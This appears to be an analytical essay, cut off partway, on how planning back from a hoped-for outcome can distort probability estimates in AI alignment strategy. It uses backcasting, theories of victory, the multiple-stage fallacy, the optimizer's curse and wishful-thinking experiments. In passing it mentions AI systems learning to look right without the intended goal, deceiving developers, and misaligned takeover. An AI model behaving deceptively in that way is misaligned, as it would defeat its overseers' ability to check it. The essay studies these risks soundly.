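# How planning from a hoped-for outcome can distort probability judgments in AI alignment

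## What success-oriented planning is, and what would count as a distortion

Success-oriented planning starts from a hoped-for outcome and works back to the steps that would bring it about. Energy analysts, military strategists and, more recently, people who work on AI safety plan this way, usually because the outcome is far off or present trends seem to lead somewhere else. The result is a description of how things could go well. The worry is that people who write or read it will conclude that things probably will go well, when nothing in the description supports that belief.

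Suppose a couple want a new kitchen by Christmas. The kitchen is desirable because they want it. It is plausible, meaning it could happen given what they know, because it is September and a fitter can do the work in ten weeks. How probable it is depends on how often similar kitchens, begun in September with similar tradespeople, are ready by Christmas. Planning backwards, the couple work out that the cupboards have to go in by mid-December, so the plaster has to be dry by the start of the month, so the electrician has to come in early November. They now know to ring the electrician this week, which is useful, but they have learned very little about whether the electrician will turn up.

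### Scenarios and the questions behind them

Futures researchers have made a similar distinction for decades. In 1981 Amara divided their field into the study of probable, possible and preferable futures. In *Consolidating backcasting*, Kishita, Höjer and Quist (2024) draw these as overlapping regions, where every probable future is possible but some preferable futures are impossible.

*Scenario types and techniques* (Börjeson, Höjer and colleagues, 2006) provides a widely used classification of scenarios, based on what the user wants to know. Predictive scenarios are about what will happen, and likelihood is central to them. Exploratory scenarios are about what can happen, and they usually come as a set of widely different futures so that an organisation can prepare for several. Normative scenarios are about how to reach a specific target. Some reach it within existing social and economic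 structures, and others require those structures to change.

In this scheme, a scenario's type depends on the question it is meant to answer, not on its content. A story in which a country runs entirely on wind and sun by 2050 could be a forecast, one of four contrasting possibilities, or a target with a route attached, and the text might be nearly the same in each case. Only the forecast requires an estimate of how likely the story is. Readers can't tell which type they have from the word "scenario", since Börjeson and colleagues deliberately let it cover forecasts too, while noting that early scenario writers such as Kahn and Wiener would have objected.

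People usually write a normative scenario because they want the future it describes, but Kishita and colleagues point out that the 2006 definition only requires a target. An analyst can therefore plan from an outcome without wanting it, although the two nearly always occur together.

### Backcasting

Backcasting is the best-developed method of this kind. The planner first chooses a desired end state, then works backwards to the steps that would produce it. Its forerunner was the "normative forecasting" of the 1960s, which Jantsch recommended for setting technological goals like Apollo's, but backcasting itself grew out of arguments about energy after the oil shocks of the 1970s. Forecasters at the time extended past trends, predicted rapidly rising demand, and concluded that the world needed large fossil and nuclear plants to meet it. Amory Lovins objected that future demand depended mainly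 on policy choices governments had not yet made. He thought it made more sense to describe a desirable energy system and ask how to get there, an approach he called "backwards-looking analysis".

Robinson (1982), in *Energy backcasting*, gave backcasting its lasting name and a procedure, which was to set policy goals and then determine how to meet them. Robinson (1990), in *Futures under glass*, extended the method to environment and development problems over 20 to 100 years. As Damsø, Christensen and Kjær (2014) quote him in *Back to the Future*, the concern is "not with what futures are likely to happen" but with how people can attain desirable ones. Dreborg took up a longer version of the passage in his 1996 essay on the method, and The Cynefin Company's *Backcasting* (2012) reprints it. There Robinson adds that a backcast tests whether the future is physically feasible and what policies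 it would take, so he makes a claim about the future's plausibility but none about its probability.

This was a considered position. Wilson, Tansey and LeRoy (2006), in *Integrating Backcasting & Decision Analytic Approaches to Policy Formulation*, explain that the distant future is unknowable partly because people's decisions will shape it, so a society can choose a future that past trends made unlikely. Comparing backcasting with decision analysis, they say that uncertainties "underpin the approach" of backcasting, but also that backcasting does not address them. Both claims seem right. Asking how likely the steps are is slightly odd when planners can decide to take them, but reasonable when the steps are up to other people.

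Damsø and colleagues planned this way for the Danish region of Zealand. Their end state was a region that supplies itself wholly from its own renewable energy in 2050. They mapped the energy system as it stood in 2008 and projected that, without intervention, demand would rise from 96 petajoules a year to 187, more than the 129 available from the region's renewable resources. Savings and efficiency measures could bring demand down to 75, so they designed a 2050 system on that basis and worked out the transition to it. The target is therefore physically achievable if people make the savings. But the region has no significant formal authority over energy planning. Municipalities, utilities and state agencies would have to carry out the plan, and the energy balance contains no estimate of the chance that they will.

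Backcasters also tend to pick targets that look unlikely to be met. Höjer and co-workers' version of the method, as Kishita and colleagues describe it, includes an early check of whether the goal seems reachable without structural change. If it does, ordinary planning is enough. The fact that somebody thought a backcast necessary is therefore, by itself, weak evidence, if anything, that current trends would miss the target.

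Some practitioners combine backcasting with exploratory work. New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet tells officials to identify the range of potential futures in a separate exercise first, so that the desired future does not become a simple projection of today. *Combining participative backcasting and exploratory scenario development* (Kok, van Vliet and colleagues, 2011) describes a panel on the future of Europe's fresh water that wrote four exploratory storylines, treated them as fixed, and then built a timeline towards a desirable future inside each one. Fifteen elements looked potentially effective in all four. This improves on planning a single path, but it yields no probability unless someone also judges how likely each storyline is and how well the elements would work.

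### Theories of victory and AI alignment

Military strategists have their own version, the theory of victory, which describes an acceptable end state and a strategy that its proponents argue would reach it. Bartholomees (2008), in *Theory of Victory*, complained that writers on war had spent centuries on how to win but had written very little about what winning is. Roberts (2020), in *On Theories of Victory, Red and Blue*, recalls urging American planners in 2015 to develop their own theories of victory in answer to Russia's and China's. Katzke and Bullock (2024), in *AI governance needs a theory of victory*, argued for using the term in AI governance, the work of steering AI through laws, institutions and company policy.

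Katzke and Bullock require an end state in which AI poses a negligible risk of existential catastrophe, either indefinitely or for long enough that humanity can plan its future with care. The strategy has to be plausible and prescribe action, so "getting lucky" does not qualify. Roberts began from a dictionary definition, "a plausible set of principles for overcoming an enemy". Both definitions use the word "plausible" rather than "probable". Katzke and Bullock also want a theory of victory to remain plausible across a range of scenarios, which is demanding, but a strategy could meet all their criteria and still be more likely to fail than work.

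AI alignment is the attempt to build AI systems that pursue what their developers and users intend, even when the systems become more capable than the people who check them. This is difficult because developers train modern systems on examples and feedback rather than writing their goals line by line. Such training favours behaviour that looks right to whoever scores it, so a system can learn to look right without having the intended goal. Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues, in *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, count takeover by powerful misaligned systems among three severe risks, along with wars arising from competition over AI and the concentration of power in a small group.

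People have mostly sound reasons for planning alignment work backwards from success. Convergence Analysis, the research group that published Katzke and Bullock's essay, holds that neither AI expertise nor forecasting methods yield reliable predictions in this field, so extrapolating from trends offers little guidance. If a failure would be permanent, trial and error is a bad way to learn. A single target may also be easier to plan for than a list of disasters. Katzke and Bullock compare this to chess, where beginners often find it easier to learn one standard arrangement of their pieces than to memorise every opening trap. They add that the easier approach might also be more likely to succeed.

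But the same conditions remove the usual check on optimism. The couple with the kitchen can ask the neighbours how long theirs took, but nobody has built superhuman AI yet, so people planning for it have no earlier case to consult.

### Four quantities

Whether planning from success distorts anyone's judgment is hard to discuss until four quantities are separate:

- the value of the outcome, or how good it would be;
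- P(C), the chance that people carry the plan out;
- P(S | C), the chance of success if they do (the bar reads "given");
- P(S), the overall chance of success.

The three probabilities fit together as follows, where "not C" means that people fail to carry the plan out:

P(S) = P(C) × P(S | C) + P(not C) × P(S | not C)

Say a couple are having their kitchen redone, and there is a 50% chance that every tradesperson comes as booked. If they all do, the chance that the kitchen is ready by Christmas is 80% rather than 100%, because there may be damp behind the wall. If they do not, the chance is 10%. The overall chance is then 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 45%. If the couple tell their friends "80%", they are giving P(S | C), the chance of success if everyone comes as booked, as though it were P(S), the overall chance of success. How much they want the kitchen does not affect the calculation.

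Errors can enter this calculation in two ways. The first involves deciding where the plan ends. If the Zealand plan includes the municipalities' energy savings, the chance that the municipalities achieve them belongs in P(C). If the plan covers only what the planners can do themselves, that chance belongs in P(S | C). Either choice is fine as long as the chance is included somewhere, but it is easy to leave it out of both.

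P(S) also depends on what counts as success. Bartholomees argues that victory is an assessment, and that people with different vantage points can legitimately disagree about it. Saddam Hussein claimed to have won the First Gulf War because his regime had survived it. If someone loosens the definition of success halfway through a discussion, P(S) will rise even though nothing in the world has changed.

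A distortion is an unwarranted change in someone's estimate of P(C), P(S | C) or P(S), caused by the value of the outcome or by the act of planning for it. The main difficulty is judging whether a change is unwarranted, because wanting an outcome and planning for it can both change its real chances. Olsen, in the Blog of the APA's *Backcasting*, points out that a scenario becomes more likely if enough people work towards it. If a couple want the kitchen badly enough to ring the electrician today instead of next week, P(C) should go up. Planning also turns up information. If the couple discover that the units take twelve weeks to arrive, every estimate should fall. An estimate is distorted when it moves further than the new effort or information justifies. Dread of failure can also distort an estimate by pushing it below what the evidence supports.

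An overly optimistic forecast does not by itself show that desire caused the error. Suppose the couple give an 80% chance that their kitchen will be ready by Christmas, and it is ready in March. That is almost no evidence of a bad forecast, since a sound 80% forecast fails one time in five. But if a thousand couples give 80% and only three hundred kitchens are ready on time, their forecasts show optimism bias, which means expectations that are systematically better than results, whatever the reason.

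There are several possible reasons. The schedule lists what has to happen and leaves out what might go wrong, so even a neighbour with no stake in the kitchen could read it and predict Christmas too. The builder may have named an early date to win the job. People also tend to go ahead with the projects whose estimates look best, so the estimates for those projects tend to be too low, even if builders' estimates are right on average.

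Desirability bias, or wishful thinking, is narrower. It occurs when wanting an outcome raises its judged probability without warrant. A researcher could test for it by giving two groups the same facts, giving only one group a reason to want the outcome, and comparing their estimates. To test for an effect of planning, the researcher would keep the stakes the same for both groups and have only one work out or read a path to the outcome. Researchers can rarely run either test outside the laboratory, because people who draw up a plan usually want it to work and aren't assigned to it at random. A record of missed deadlines is therefore much better evidence that planners make errors than of why they make them.

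## The logic of reasoning back from success

Someone who plans back from success starts by listing critical assumptions, the claims that must be true for the plan to work. For example, a plan for AI alignment might assume that developers will have a reliable way to tell when an AI system is deceiving them. Even if developers have this in most of the futures where alignment succeeds, it does not follow that they probably will have it.

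### Mistaking a condition for a forecast

Some invented numbers show how far apart P(A | success) and P(A) can be. Say A has a 10% chance of being true. If it is true, alignment succeeds half the time. If it is false, alignment succeeds one time in a hundred, by some route nobody planned. Out of 1,000 possible futures, A is true in 100, and 50 of those go well. A is false in the other 900, and 9 of those go well. That makes 59 successes, and A is true in 50 of them:

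P(success) = 0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.059

P(A | success) = 0.05 / 0.059 ≈ 0.85

A planner working backwards would correctly find that A is true in 85% of the good futures. The error is to use 85% in the plan as the probability that A is true, which is still 10%. Recalculating the chance of success from the wrong figure gives 43% instead of 6%. Repeating the exercise from 85% would raise the estimate for A to 99.6%, even though the planner had learned nothing about deception.

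Writers can easily slip from assuming success to predicting it through their wording, though probably nobody does so in an explicit calculation. An author writes "assuming this works out" on page one and "once developers can detect deception" by page ten. Anyone who starts reading at page ten will take the second phrase for a prediction.

P(A | success) measures how much success depends on A. If success were impossible without A, P(A | success) would be 100%, even if A had only a one-in-a-million chance of being true. So the assumptions that look most certain when we reason back from success are often just the ones the plan requires.

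Reasoning back from success is sound when the success has happened. A historian who knows that an army won can infer that its supply lines probably held. It is also a sound way to decide what to work on or check first, since A matters a great deal here however likely it is. It can also correct an estimate that was too high, and done properly it should quite often make people more pessimistic. Suppose the planner had vaguely put success at 30% before noticing A. Even if A guaranteed success, the probability of success would be only 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.01, or about 11%, so either the 30% has to come down or one of the other numbers has to go up.

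### Chains of steps

Most plans need several things to go right in a row. If a plan has six steps with an 80% chance each, the chance that they all succeed is about 26% (0.8⁶). Each step looks likely to succeed, but the chance that all the steps so far have succeeded falls below 50% at the fourth. For the whole plan to have an 80% chance, each step would need about 96%.

Small errors compound across steps. If a planner gives each of six steps an 80% chance and the right figure is 70%, the plan has about a 12% chance of success, less than half the 26% the planner expects.

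This multiplication is correct only if each 80% is a conditional probability, the chance that a step succeeds given that all the earlier ones did. If 80% is each step's chance considered alone, the chance that all six succeed could be anywhere from zero to 80%, depending on how the steps are connected. Six steps that all depend on one government staying interested might succeed or fail together, in which case the chance is 80%. The chance would be zero if the failures were spread across the possible futures so that at least one step failed in each.

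Fallbacks also change the result. If every step has a fallback that works half the time when the first attempt fails, each step's chance of success rises to 90% and the plan's rises to 53%. A planner who ignores the fallbacks and multiplies the original figures will get an estimate about half as high as it should be.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican presidential nomination. He gave Trump about a 50% chance at each, and so an overall chance of 2%. By late March 2016 Trump had got through four of them. By Silver's figures, his chance of getting through the last two should have been 25%, but prediction markets put it at about 75%.

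In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, the AI risk theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky treated this as a clear case of a common mistake. He argued that anyone can make almost any event look improbable by dividing it into enough stages.

Yudkowsky's main point is that people have to estimate each stage's probability as if the earlier stages had already succeeded. To estimate the fifth stage, Silver had to imagine a Trump who had already won the first four, and that Trump was a much stronger candidate than the one Silver saw in August. Yudkowsky thinks that even people who know this will adjust too little, because an imagined surprise moves them less than a real one. People also leave out alternative routes to the outcome. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, a later version of the argument, points out that Silver's last stage, a fight at the party convention, never took place because Trump already had enough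 delegates.

People are also reluctant to give extreme probabilities. Suppose an event is 90% likely and a sceptic divides it into five stages. Each stage should get about 98%, but people who have read about overconfidence may feel that 85% is more responsible. Five stages at 85% multiply to 44%, and a sceptic who wants a lower figure can always add another stage.

Yudkowsky's conclusion that nobody should reason this way seems too strong, because the probability of several things all happening is the product of their conditional probabilities, and people who refuse to multiply still have to get their estimate from somewhere. Jeff Kaufman, whose estimate of his chances of revival after being frozen had been Yudkowsky's worst example, made a good defence in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). He wrote that his stages were conditional and that a footnote had explained this. For example, he had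 given a low chance to "too expensive to run me in simulation" because a world that had got that far would have very cheap computers. He had also wanted the answer to be high and, before building the model, had set the threshold at which he would sign up.

Kaufman conceded that it is hard to imagine having seen the earlier stages succeed, and that his first version had several "other" categories that together came to a 75% chance of failure. But he thinks that listing the steps helps people avoid the planning fallacy, which is underestimating the difficulty of one's own project despite knowing that similar projects overran. Businesses estimate sales this way, using the share of people who complete each step towards buying, and he says the results are far better than guessing the total. Commenting on one of Kaufman's Facebook posts, a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting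 tournament, recalled that the top forecasters there used the method all the time. Neither these examples nor the one failed forecast about Trump is systematic evidence.

People who plan from success can make the mirror-image mistake with routes instead of stages, by treating them as independent when they aren't. Seven independent routes to a good outcome, each with a 10% chance of working, give a 52% chance that at least one works. But suppose all seven need AI companies to be willing to slow down, which has a 20% chance, and each route independently has a 50% chance of working if they are. Each route still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance that at least one works is now just under 20%. Adding more routes with the same requirement could not raise it above 20%.

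### Ten steps to transformative AI

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) is the best-known use of a long chain of conditional estimates in AI forecasting. It was an entry for an essay contest whose judges put the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2043 between about 10% and 45%. The essay defines "transformative AGI" as AI that can do nearly all valuable work, including manual work, for $25 an hour or less. Each estimate below assumes that the steps above it have happened, and the last column shows the estimates multiplied together.

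| Step, by 2043 | Estimate | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| People find a way for AGIs to learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| People invent cheap, good robots and build them at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power expands massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.7% |
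| AI-caused delay does not derail progress | 90% | 0.7% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% | 0.5% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | 0.4% |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% | 0.4% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledged the objection that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". They replied that their steps were general enough to cover most routes, and that their conditional estimates differed from their unconditional ones. In a world on its way to transformative AGI, they expected much faster construction of chip factories, but also more regulation and a greater risk of war. They were not pessimists about AI in general, since Sanders worked at OpenAI and the same framework implied that transformative AGI was rather likely by 2100.

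Events since then have counted most against the estimates at the top of the table. The essay's case for doubting the algorithms rested in large part on AI's years of failure at ordinary jobs such as driving. Passengers in several American cities can now hail a driverless taxi, which the two forecasters had allowed for within the decade. AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The essay estimated that an AGI needing as much computation as a human brain would cost about $1 million an hour on 2023 hardware. Today's agents may lack some of an AGI's abilities, but they cost far less than that to run.

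AI systems still fall short of doing nearly all jobs, and cheap robots that could do most manual work do not exist. The first three steps are therefore still uncertain, but the estimates of 60%, 40% and 16% now look low. Raising them to, say, 90%, 80% and 50% without changing the other estimates increases the total from 0.4% to 3.7%. Treating all three steps as certain increases it to just over 10%, about the level that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders said their readers would find it difficult to exceed.

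The other estimates probably should not stay the same, either. If the software arrives in 2030 rather than 2042, people have twelve more years to build the robots and factories, and a recession would have to do much more damage to delay the result past 2043. The later estimates assumed only that the earlier steps would happen by 2043, not that they would happen early. Yudkowsky described this difficulty with conditioning, and it affects even forecasters who try to guard against it. The forecast could still turn out right, since 2043 is seventeen years away.

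### Acting on an unlikely assumption

None of this means that a plan has to rest on likely assumptions. Return to A, with its 10% chance, and suppose a research group must choose between two projects. The first helps only if A is true, and then it raises the chance of success by 30 percentage points. The second helps only if A is false, and then it adds 2 points. Their expected contributions are:

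First project: 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.030

Second project: 0.90 × 0.02 = 0.018

The first project is better, although the group should expect its work to be wasted nine times out of ten. Nobody has to believe that A is more likely than 10% to choose it. A planner can say "we are working as if A were true" and also "A probably isn't true" without contradiction.

The choice still depends on A's probability. With these numbers, the first project is better as long as A has more than about a 6% chance. If an unbiased estimate were 3%, but the group had convinced itself that the chance was 10% because A was pleasant to think about, it would pick the wrong project. A group that acts on an unlikely outcome therefore still needs to estimate its probability.

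The calculation also assumes that the first project does no harm when A is false. But a company might trust a method of detecting deception that doesn't work, and release a system it would otherwise have held back. If that lowers the chance of success by 5 percentage points in the worlds where A is false, the project's expected contribution becomes 0.030 − 0.045, or −0.015, and the group would do better to do nothing. The first project is worse than the second once the harm exceeds about 1.3 points, and worse than doing nothing once it exceeds about 3.3.

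A project can do only as much harm as there is to lose. A planner who thinks success without A has a 1% chance will conclude that the project can lower that chance by at most 1 percentage point, so almost any gamble on A looks worth taking. If the chance were really 10%, the project could lower it by up to 10 points, which the same planner would see as serious harm. Deep pessimism about the alternatives can therefore make a reckless plan seem justified as easily as optimism about the plan itself can.

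### Stacked assumptions and "playing to your outs"

By 2022 Yudkowsky thought that humanity was very likely doomed, and that other people were misusing the argument for reasoning back from success. As he described it, someone learns of a problem that would make their plan fail, reasons that all is lost if the problem is real, and so assumes that it isn't. Then they do the same with another problem. He called these assumptions "comfortable improbabilities".

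If A has a 10% chance and the planner adds two more assumptions at 10% each, all independent, the plan applies in one world in a thousand. Raising the chance of success by 30 percentage points in that world adds 0.0003 to the overall chance, a sixtieth of what the modest second project offers. A planner who multiplied the probabilities would notice this, but people who adopt assumptions one at a time, in different conversations and for different reasons, tend not to. One commentator on the dispute remembered Yudkowsky saying that a person gets to adopt such an assumption approximately once.

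His alternative was the slogan "death with dignity", by which he meant that people should keep living mentally in the world they believe is real and judge a project by how much it raises the log odds of survival. The odds of an event are its chance of happening divided by its chance of not happening, and on a logarithmic scale every doubling of the odds counts the same. Going from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000 therefore adds as much "dignity" as going from 10% to 18%. The second change saves hundreds of times more lives in expectation, so the scale is best understood as a way to stay motivated when every available improvement is tiny.

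Jeffrey Ladish agreed with most of this but disliked the slogan. In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, he borrowed a phrase from the card game Magic: The Gathering, where an "out" is a card that would still let a losing player win. A good player who is far behind stops trying to limit the damage, works out which draws could save the game, and plays as if one of them is coming, while knowing that she will probably lose.

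Ladish denied that this licenses comfortable improbabilities, which he distinguished from things that have to work if humanity is to avoid extinction. He argued that any successful plan will probably need several things to go right, so it is reasonable to work on one even if the others are unlikely to come together. A simple calculation supports his argument. Suppose survival requires six things, five of which have a 50% chance each, and someone can raise the chance of the sixth from 20% to 40%. All five go right about 3% of the time, so the work raises the chance of survival by roughly 0.6 percentage points. This gain is small, but it already accounts for the chance that any of the other five fails.

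The problem is the phrase "have to". A card player knows the deck, but several people replied to Ladish that nobody knows all the outs in AI alignment, and that a planner who treats the known ones as the only ones may ruin others without noticing. In the example that began this section, 9 of the 59 successes happened without A, and someone convinced that A was strictly necessary would put no value on them. Another reply was that one of the outs may be that the situation is less bad than it looks. If so, desperate moves are usually worse than ordinary sensible ones.

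Other objections were that a hundred people each playing to a different out could easily work at cross-purposes, and that it is easier to devise a plan that does great damage than one that solves the problem. Ladish agreed that the worry about damage was legitimate but thought a shortage of good plans was the bigger problem, and mentioned a leading alignment researcher whose motivation had suffered from hearing that every plan would fail.

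He also said that he and Yudkowsky were recommending the same strategy under different names, which seems right. Both want people to work on long shots while believing that they are long shots. They disagree about which slogan makes it easier to keep the belief separate from the effort, a psychological question that reasoning alone can't settle.

### Choosing the best-looking plan

A planner who avoids all the mistakes described so far can still end up too optimistic by choosing the plan with the highest estimated chance of success. Suppose ten plans each have a 30% chance of success, and an analyst's estimates are as likely to be too high as too low. The errors have a standard deviation, or typical size, of 10 percentage points. The analyst recommends the plan with the highest estimate, which on average will be about 45%, even though that plan has the same 30% chance as the other nine.

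In a 2006 paper, James Smith and Robert Winkler called the tendency to overrate the best-looking option the "optimizer's curse". They calculated that the best-looking of three equally good options is overrated by 0.85 standard deviations on average, and the best-looking of ten by 1.54. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that choosing the highest estimate never produces an underestimate on average. The highest estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best option. Since that second estimate is right on average, the highest estimate is on average at least as high as the truly best option's value, which is at least as high as the chosen option's value.

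Expected disappointment is greatest when the options are equally good. When one plan is better than the rest, the analyst more often picks it because it is better, and the disappointment shrinks, though less than the 2006 paper reported. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected an error in their simulation in that paper. For three options whose true values lie one standard deviation apart, the corrected expected disappointment is 0.54 standard deviations, up from 0.22.

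Errors that the plans share reduce the curse, because they raise or lower all the estimates together and don't affect which plan ranks highest. Alignment plans probably share many such errors. But if all ten plans rest on the same overly optimistic view of how AI training works, the analyst will still overrate all of them.

The winner's curse is a related problem in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be whoever most overestimated the prize's value. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) reports that when oil companies bid for leases on Alaska's North Slope in 1969, the winning bids totalled $900 million and the second-highest bids $370 million. In classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, the average winning bid was $10.01. Bidders differ in bias as well as luck, so the selection also favours those most biased towards high estimates. For the same reason, a funder who chooses among alignment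 proposals by the applicants' own estimates of success will tend to fund the most hopeful applicants.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, which is a judgment of how good such plans generally are, made before looking at this one. The less reliable the estimate, the further it should move towards the prior. If plans of this kind average 30%, and their true chances vary about as much as the analyst's errors do, an estimate of 45% should come down to about 37.5%. A comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an essay that explains the method, shows how the correction can change which option is chosen. In the commenter's example, one box is reliably marked 50 coins, and nine others have very unreliable labels, the highest of which is 60. Each of the nine actually holds 45 coins, so the box marked 50 is the better choice.

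Ben-Haim, like other readers of that essay, asks where the prior should come from. With no earlier cases of superhuman AI to consult, two careful people can start from very different priors and never be corrected. Both should still lower their estimate for the option that looks best, but neither can say with much confidence by how much.

### Plans that help to bring themselves about

Many futures researchers would consider this arithmetic somewhat irrelevant. In *Walking together by asking questions*, Saglietti, Holmén and Holmberg (2026) share the early backcasters' view that people can choose a future that looks unlikely. They pair backcasting with prefiguration, in which people try to live out the society they hope for, as eco-villages do. On this view, publishing a plan can attract people and money and so make its outcome more likely. A related argument is that judgments of plausibility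 favour the status quo. People tend to call a future implausible when it departs from present trends and institutions, so planners who consider only futures judged plausible will mostly plan for futures much like the present.

Even if both arguments are true, they justify less optimism than they seem to. Suppose that publishing the plan that relies on A doubles the chance of A from 10% to 20%, which would be a large effect. The chance of success then rises from 6% to 11%. A planner who announced a 43% chance of success would still be badly wrong, because for that figure to be accurate, publication would have to raise the chance of A to 85%. Defenders of these arguments therefore need to show how large the effect is, by comparing the outcomes of published goals with those of similar unpublished goals.

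They would also have to show that enthusiasm for the plan can affect whether the assumption is true. A government may fund research because a plan inspired its ministers. But whether a deceptive AI system leaves any trace that researchers could read is a fact about the system, and enthusiasm can only help them find out sooner. A hopeful plan can also make success less likely, if readers conclude that success is assured and turn to something else. In 2000 the leaders of the European Union announced that it would have the world's most competitive knowledge-based economy by 2010, but it missed that goal.

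The claim to test about the status quo is that futures people dismiss as implausible come about more often than they expect. In 1920, for example, the *New York Times* declared that rockets could not work in space, and it printed its retraction while Apollo 11 was on its way to the Moon. But famous examples are a biased sample, because few people remember the visions that never came about.

Self-driving cars were a hoped-for outcome that powerful people repeatedly announced, and companies and investors spent about $100 billion in a decade trying to achieve it. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders listed 31 predictions of when the cars would arrive, made between 1940 and 2023 by carmakers, technology executives and others. They graded 27 as over-optimistic and the other four as too early to call. The list is not a fair sample of predictions, because they were looking for examples of over-optimism and several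 of the forecasters had cars to sell. The announcements may well have helped to put driverless taxis on the road, but anyone who planned around the predicted dates would have waited years for the cars.

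## Experiments on whether wanting an outcome makes it seem likelier

Several of the people who announced self-driving cars too early sold cars. Some may have entered the business because they already believed self-driving cars were coming, so their announcements don't show that wanting the technology made it seem closer.

In the American presidential election of 1932, 93% of Roosevelt's supporters expected him to win, and 73% of Hoover's supporters expected Hoover to win. Krizan and Windschitl (2007), in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*, point out that such figures have several possible explanations. Supporters may expect their candidate to win because they want him to. But what they know about a candidate may also make them both like him and rate his chances highly, and some people switch to whoever looks likely to win. The same ambiguity arises when panels of experts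 rate both how desirable and how probable an event is.

Researchers get around this by randomly assigning which outcome participants want, often with money. An experimenter tells half the participants that they will win a dollar if an event happens and the other half that they will lose a dollar, then asks everyone how likely the event is. The experimenter picks an event that participants can't influence, so these experiments don't test the planning fallacy.

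### Drawing marked cards

The classic version uses packs of cards, some of which are marked. Participants learn what share of the pack is marked and whether drawing a marked card would gain or lose them points, then say whether they expect to draw one. Marks tried this with children in 1951. When one card in ten was marked, almost half the children expected to draw a marked card if it would gain them a point, and none did if it would lose them one. Irwin repeated the experiment with students in 1953 and found a much smaller difference. Across all the packs, 61% expected a marked card when it would gain them points and 48% when it would lose them points.

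Rotter objected in 1954 that the participants might only be stating their wishes, since they had no reason to separate what they wanted from what they expected. Later experimenters told people to be accurate, or paid them for accuracy, but the effect shrank very little.

Krizan and Windschitl collected the experiments that varied desire in this way, excluding any that showed only optimism or a correlation. They found 30, which they later called a surprisingly low number in *Wishful Thinking about the Future* (2009). The table gives their pooled results as odds ratios. A ratio of 1 means desire made no difference. A ratio of 2.26 means that if 40% of people predict a card when it is unwelcome, about 60% predict it when it is welcome.

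| Event | Kind of answer | Odds ratio | Samples pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games of chance | Yes-or-no prediction | 2.26 | 12 |
| Games of chance | Likelihood or confidence | 1.01 | 9 |
| Contests and other less random events | Likelihood | about 1.4 | 5 |
| Contests and other less random events | Yes-or-no prediction | no experiments found | 0 |

In games of chance, wanting a card made people much more likely to predict it but had no detectable effect on how probable they said it was. For contests and similar events, wanting an outcome had a small effect on how likely people judged it to be, about a fifth of a standard deviation, and the results varied a lot between experiments.

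The top row is weaker evidence of distorted belief than it looks. The effect on predictions tended to be largest when exactly half the pack was marked, so that the odds favored neither prediction. Someone who predicts "marked" because a marked card would win them a dollar, but still puts the chance at 50%, has made no mistake.

But the second row isn't a very good test either. If an experimenter says that five of the ten cards are marked, almost anyone can work out that the probability is 50%, however much they want the dollar. To find out whether desire distorts probability judgments, researchers need events whose probability people have to judge for themselves.

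### The "elusive" effect

In the first four experiments of *The Elusive Wishful Thinking Effect* (Bar-Hillel and Budescu, 1995), participants looked at a grid of coloured squares or a jar of coloured beads and estimated the chance of drawing one of the colours at random, without being told the proportions. Their estimates were no higher when the colour would win them money than when it would lose them money, and in two of the experiments they were slightly lower.

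The same researchers then tried short stories about two rivals, such as two firms bidding for a contract. Asking participants to imagine that they held stock in one of the firms had no effect. Promising them a ticket for a $75 lottery if one side won made them judge that side slightly more likely to win. The effect disappeared when the researchers repeated the lottery offer with a real event, a move of at least 20 points in the Dow Jones index within a week. This time they had also offered $20 to the most accurate participant, and participants' comments led them to suspect that this prize had suppressed any bias.

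In *Predicting World Cup results*, Bar-Hillel, Budescu and Amar (2008) looked for wishful thinking during a football World Cup, where it ought to be easy to find. They promised participants money if a randomly chosen team won its next game. These participants rated the team's chances higher than did others who would be paid if its opponent won, which looks like desirability bias. But in a follow-up, participants also rated a team's chances higher when the researchers merely drew attention to it, without promising money. In the working paper, the researchers reported that the two effects were very similar in size. They concluded that the money might have worked only by making people notice the team, an effect known as salience.

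Salience can't explain the marked-card predictions, because a card that costs a dollar stands out about as much as one that wins a dollar, yet people predicted the costly card less often. Salience is a serious alternative explanation in experiments that assign each participant one team to support, because participants both want that team to win and are thinking about it. Anyone who plans from success also both wants the outcome and is thinking about it. If salience causes the optimism, a planner who didn't care about the outcome could be just as optimistic after spending a month on the plan, and one who spent the month thinking about disasters could become too pessimistic.

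Other experiments with contests gave more support, though inconsistent, for an effect of desire. Price split people into two arbitrary teams for a darts game and found that they rated their own side's chances 3 to 10 percentage points higher than their opponents did. In an experiment by Klein, participants stood to win $15 if a particular competitor won a contest at estimating numbers of dots. The prize raised their estimates of that competitor's chances only if they had first seen the competitor win the opening round. This suggests that people gave a good early result more weight when they wanted the competitor to win. Krizan and Windschitl found no overall effect in a trivia contest where participants earned more if their teammate won. They were too optimistic about the teammate on easy subjects such as fast food chains, and too pessimistic on hard ones such as baroque music.

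### Hopeful guesses and sober estimates

Earlier experiments had found that wanting an outcome reliably changed people's predictions but had little effect on the probabilities they gave. To explain this, Windschitl, Smith and colleagues (2010) proposed in *The desirability bias in predictions* that people mostly assess evidence realistically, but when they have to guess, they guess the outcome they want.

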